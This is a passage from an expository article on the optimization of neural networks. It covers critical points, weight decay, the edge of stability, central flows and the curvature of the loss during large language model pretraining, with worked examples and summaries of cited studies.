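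When different tokens follow the same context, the best prediction divides the probability among them. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and a context occurs four times, three times followed by the first token and once by the second. The loss is lowest when the model gives the first token probability ¾, which happens when its score is higher than the second token's by log 3, or about 1.1. The average loss is then 0.56 and cannot go lower, because the model makes the same prediction each time it sees the context.

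Merging the copies of each context and using the observed frequencies as targets repairs the lemma. If the score differences for the distinct contexts have independent derivatives, the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies at every critical point, so every critical point is a global minimum. But if some token never follows a context, the probability that minimizes the loss for that token is zero, which again requires infinite scores. With tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, nearly every context has such a token.

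Weight decay keeps the weights finite, but it can also remove critical points. Transformers contain normalization layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying the weights θ by a positive number can leave the loss unchanged. When it does, the gradient is at right angles to θ. A penalty of (ζ/2)|θ|² adds ζθ to the gradient. The original gradient can't cancel this term because it has no component along θ. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) concludes that the penalized loss has no critical points. In practice, normalization layers add a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero. Critical points can then exist, but only where the layer's input is about as small as ε and the loss curves extremely sharply.

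### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specialized dataset. Kalra and colleagues trained the OLMo-2 7B checkpoint on 1 billion tokens, which gives seven weights per token, enough for the per-example gradients to be independent. For all the score differences to be independent with a vocabulary of 50,000, the dataset could have at most about 140,000 tokens.

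The gradients can be dependent even when the network has enough weights. Even if they are independent at almost every setting of the weights, the exceptions could include bad minima, as in Nguyen and Hein's theorem.

The convergence proofs for very wide networks assume random starting weights, which ensure that the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix is not too close to zero. Pretrained weights don't guarantee this. For a small enough dataset, one could measure that eigenvalue at the checkpoint instead of assuming random weights, but one would also have to prove that the kernel changes little during fine-tuning.

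Fine-tuning is usually also meant to preserve what the model already knows, which these theorems don't cover. Kalra and colleagues mixed mathematical text with different amounts of pretraining text and measured how large an update could be before it raised the loss on various tasks. When the mix was mostly mathematics, the pretraining loss was about ten times as sensitive to the updates as the other losses. After training on 1 billion tokens, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was usually best when the updates were large enough to raise the pretraining loss, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was best when the updates were too small to raise it. A mix with about 60 percent pretraining text gave a good compromise. A model at a global minimum of the fine-tuning loss would therefore not necessarily be the most useful one.

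### Large steps and sharp minima

Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum where the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is above 2/η. The parabola ½Sx² shows why. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, and if the curvature S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude.

Large steps can help training escape a bad minimum, as in the two-unit network with targets 1 and 2. The sharpness is 2 at the bad minimum (0.6, 0.4) and 1 at the global minimum (1, −2). From (0.3, 0.1), small steps lead to the bad minimum. With a step size of 1.1, the weights overshoot it and move to (0.96, 0.76) and then to (0.168, −0.032). The two weights now have opposite signs, and training converges to (1, −2). The loss rises from 2.18 to 2.28 over the first two steps, then falls to 0.02 on the third. Large steps cannot escape a bad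 minimum where all the units are off, because the loss there is completely flat.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that training tends to move towards this limit. In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images at every step. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness rose to the threshold of 200. The weights then began to oscillate, and after about 215 more steps the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above the threshold, while the loss fluctuated but continued to fall over longer periods.

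This regime is called the edge of stability. Training with steps small enough to avoid it can be very slow. In one comparison using cross-entropy loss, training took 3,700 steps with such a step size and 1,000 with a larger one. In an approximation of gradient flow on a VGG image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient flow, which many convergence proofs use, can therefore pass through regions where gradient descent with ordinary step sizes is unstable.

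Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why the oscillations do not keep growing. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point w at a distance x along the sharpest direction u. The gradient is then approximately

∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w),

where S is the sharpness at w. The middle term changes sign with x and averages out. The last term is always positive in x², so on average the oscillation pushes the weights towards lower sharpness.

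Averaging over the oscillations gives a smooth path called the central flow. If one direction is oscillating, this path follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the average of x². Its value is whatever keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the flow stayed close to the actual weights, while gradient flow moved away from them. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training. The approximation is also less accurate with cross-entropy and may fail for ReLU networks.

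The central flow can stop where the formula's two terms cancel, even though the gradient of the loss is not zero there. Such a point has the lowest loss among nearby weights with sharpness of at most 2/η, but it is not a critical point of the loss, so landscape theorems about critical points do not apply to it.

### Training that levels off without reaching a critical point

The loss can also settle while the weights keep moving. With a step size of 1.5, the two-unit network's weights start at (0.3, 0.1), move to (1.2, 1.0), (−0.6, −0.8) and (−1.5, −1.7), then return to their starting point. In exact arithmetic, they repeat this cycle forever. The average loss stays at 1.70, although the gradient is never zero.

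Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, report similar behaviour in larger networks. They trained ResNet-101 on ImageNet for 90 passes and divided the step size by ten every 30 passes. In each 30-pass period, the loss levelled off while the length of the full gradient stayed roughly the same. In separate runs with constant step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, smaller steps led to larger gradients. The gradient did not vanish when they extended the 0.01 run to 300 passes.

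Sampling error does not explain why the gradient stayed away from zero. The gradient's estimated length fell from 2.68 to 0.70 as the sample grew to about 160,000 images, but it had almost stopped changing by then. The kinks of the ReLU do not explain the effect either, because a small Transformer-XL language model, which is differentiable, showed it even more clearly on WikiText-103. The gradient did approach zero on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet could fit the training data.

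Whether gradients shrink during training seems to depend on the task. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that gradients shrank under good optimizers for CIFAR-10 and the language model BERT. They hardly shrank for GPT-2 and grew for ImageNet, even though training was still making progress.

How much further the loss can fall depends on the curvature as well as the gradient. If a gradient of length 0.70 points along a direction with curvature 1,000, the lowest point in that direction is only 0.0007 away and the loss there is 0.00025 lower. If the curvature is 1, the loss can fall by about 0.25. Training may therefore end very close to the floor of a valley without reaching a critical point.

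Zhang and colleagues prove that for cross-entropy with weight decay, the average change in loss per step approaches zero if the starting weights and step size are small enough. The proof does not require the gradient to vanish or the network to fit its data. It does not show whether the final loss is high or low, so it cannot replace a theorem about bad minima.

### Curvature during pretraining

The sharpness of a language model's loss, which is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, takes a lot of computation to find. Kalra and colleagues instead estimate it by dividing 2 by the smallest step size at which the next update would raise the loss. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that another estimate, based on small changes to the weights, closely followed the true sharpness of the small model Pythia-14m throughout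 pretraining.

Kalra and colleagues measured sharpness in OLMo-2 7B and found that it fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pretraining and mid-training. They expected the rise because the step size η was falling for most of that time, which raises the stability threshold 2/η.

Zhou and colleagues also found an early fall, in models with 93 million to 530 million weights. The sharpness was very low at the random start, jumped after the first update and then dropped. This result is compatible with the rise that Cohen and colleagues observed, although Zhou and colleagues present it as the opposite. The fall happened early in training, and their runs kept the step size constant after its initial increase, so they lacked the later step-size decay that accompanied rising sharpness in OLMo-2. When they raised the step size to its peak within 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled.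 Training later made progress again, so the stall was not a bad minimum.

Later in training, the noise in the gradient mattered more. With batches of 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens and the same number of steps, larger batches led to lower loss, and smaller ones to wider basins. Zhou and colleagues explain this with a model in which training favours basins with a low value of

L + (τ/2) log det H,

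where L is the loss at the bottom of the basin, H is the Hessian there, and τ is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. More noise therefore gives more weight to flatness.

A test supported the role of this ratio. After 10 billion tokens, dividing the step size by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or doing both by a factor of four led to nearly the same loss curve. Dividing only the step size by four did not. The evidence for basins is weaker. Zhou and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction, which mainly shows the average curvature over millions of directions. A point can look like the bottom of a basin in such a plot even if the loss curves downwards in some directions.

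Cai, Huang and colleagues found directions in which the loss curves downward throughout pretraining (*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, 2026). They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs of GPT-style models with 43 million to 787 million weights. After the early phase, the strongest downward curvature was at most a tenth of the strongest upward curvature. They estimated downward curvature for the average loss over the data because a single batch can exaggerate it.

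These checkpoints are not local minima, good or bad, because the loss curves downwards in at least one direction at each of them. This also conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' model, which assumes that late training moves around a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Their prediction about step size and batch size may still hold, since it matched the experiments.

Language models do not always end pretraining at the edge of stability. To test this, Cai and colleagues replaced the loss near each checkpoint with a quadratic approximation and added enough upward curvature to cancel the downward curvature. They then simulated training at several step sizes. In one example, the simulation stayed bounded at the actual step size but diverged when they increased it by 20 percent. Many checkpoints were similarly close to instability. Others were well within the stable range, especially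 after a large cut in step size or with small batches.

These runs used AdamW, and Cai and colleagues leave Muon for future work. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) defines a sharpness suited to Muon's updates. This sharpness covers all the weight matrices that Muon trains, with the other weights held fixed. The paper's search for the sharpest direction gave stable estimates but is not guaranteed to have found the maximum.
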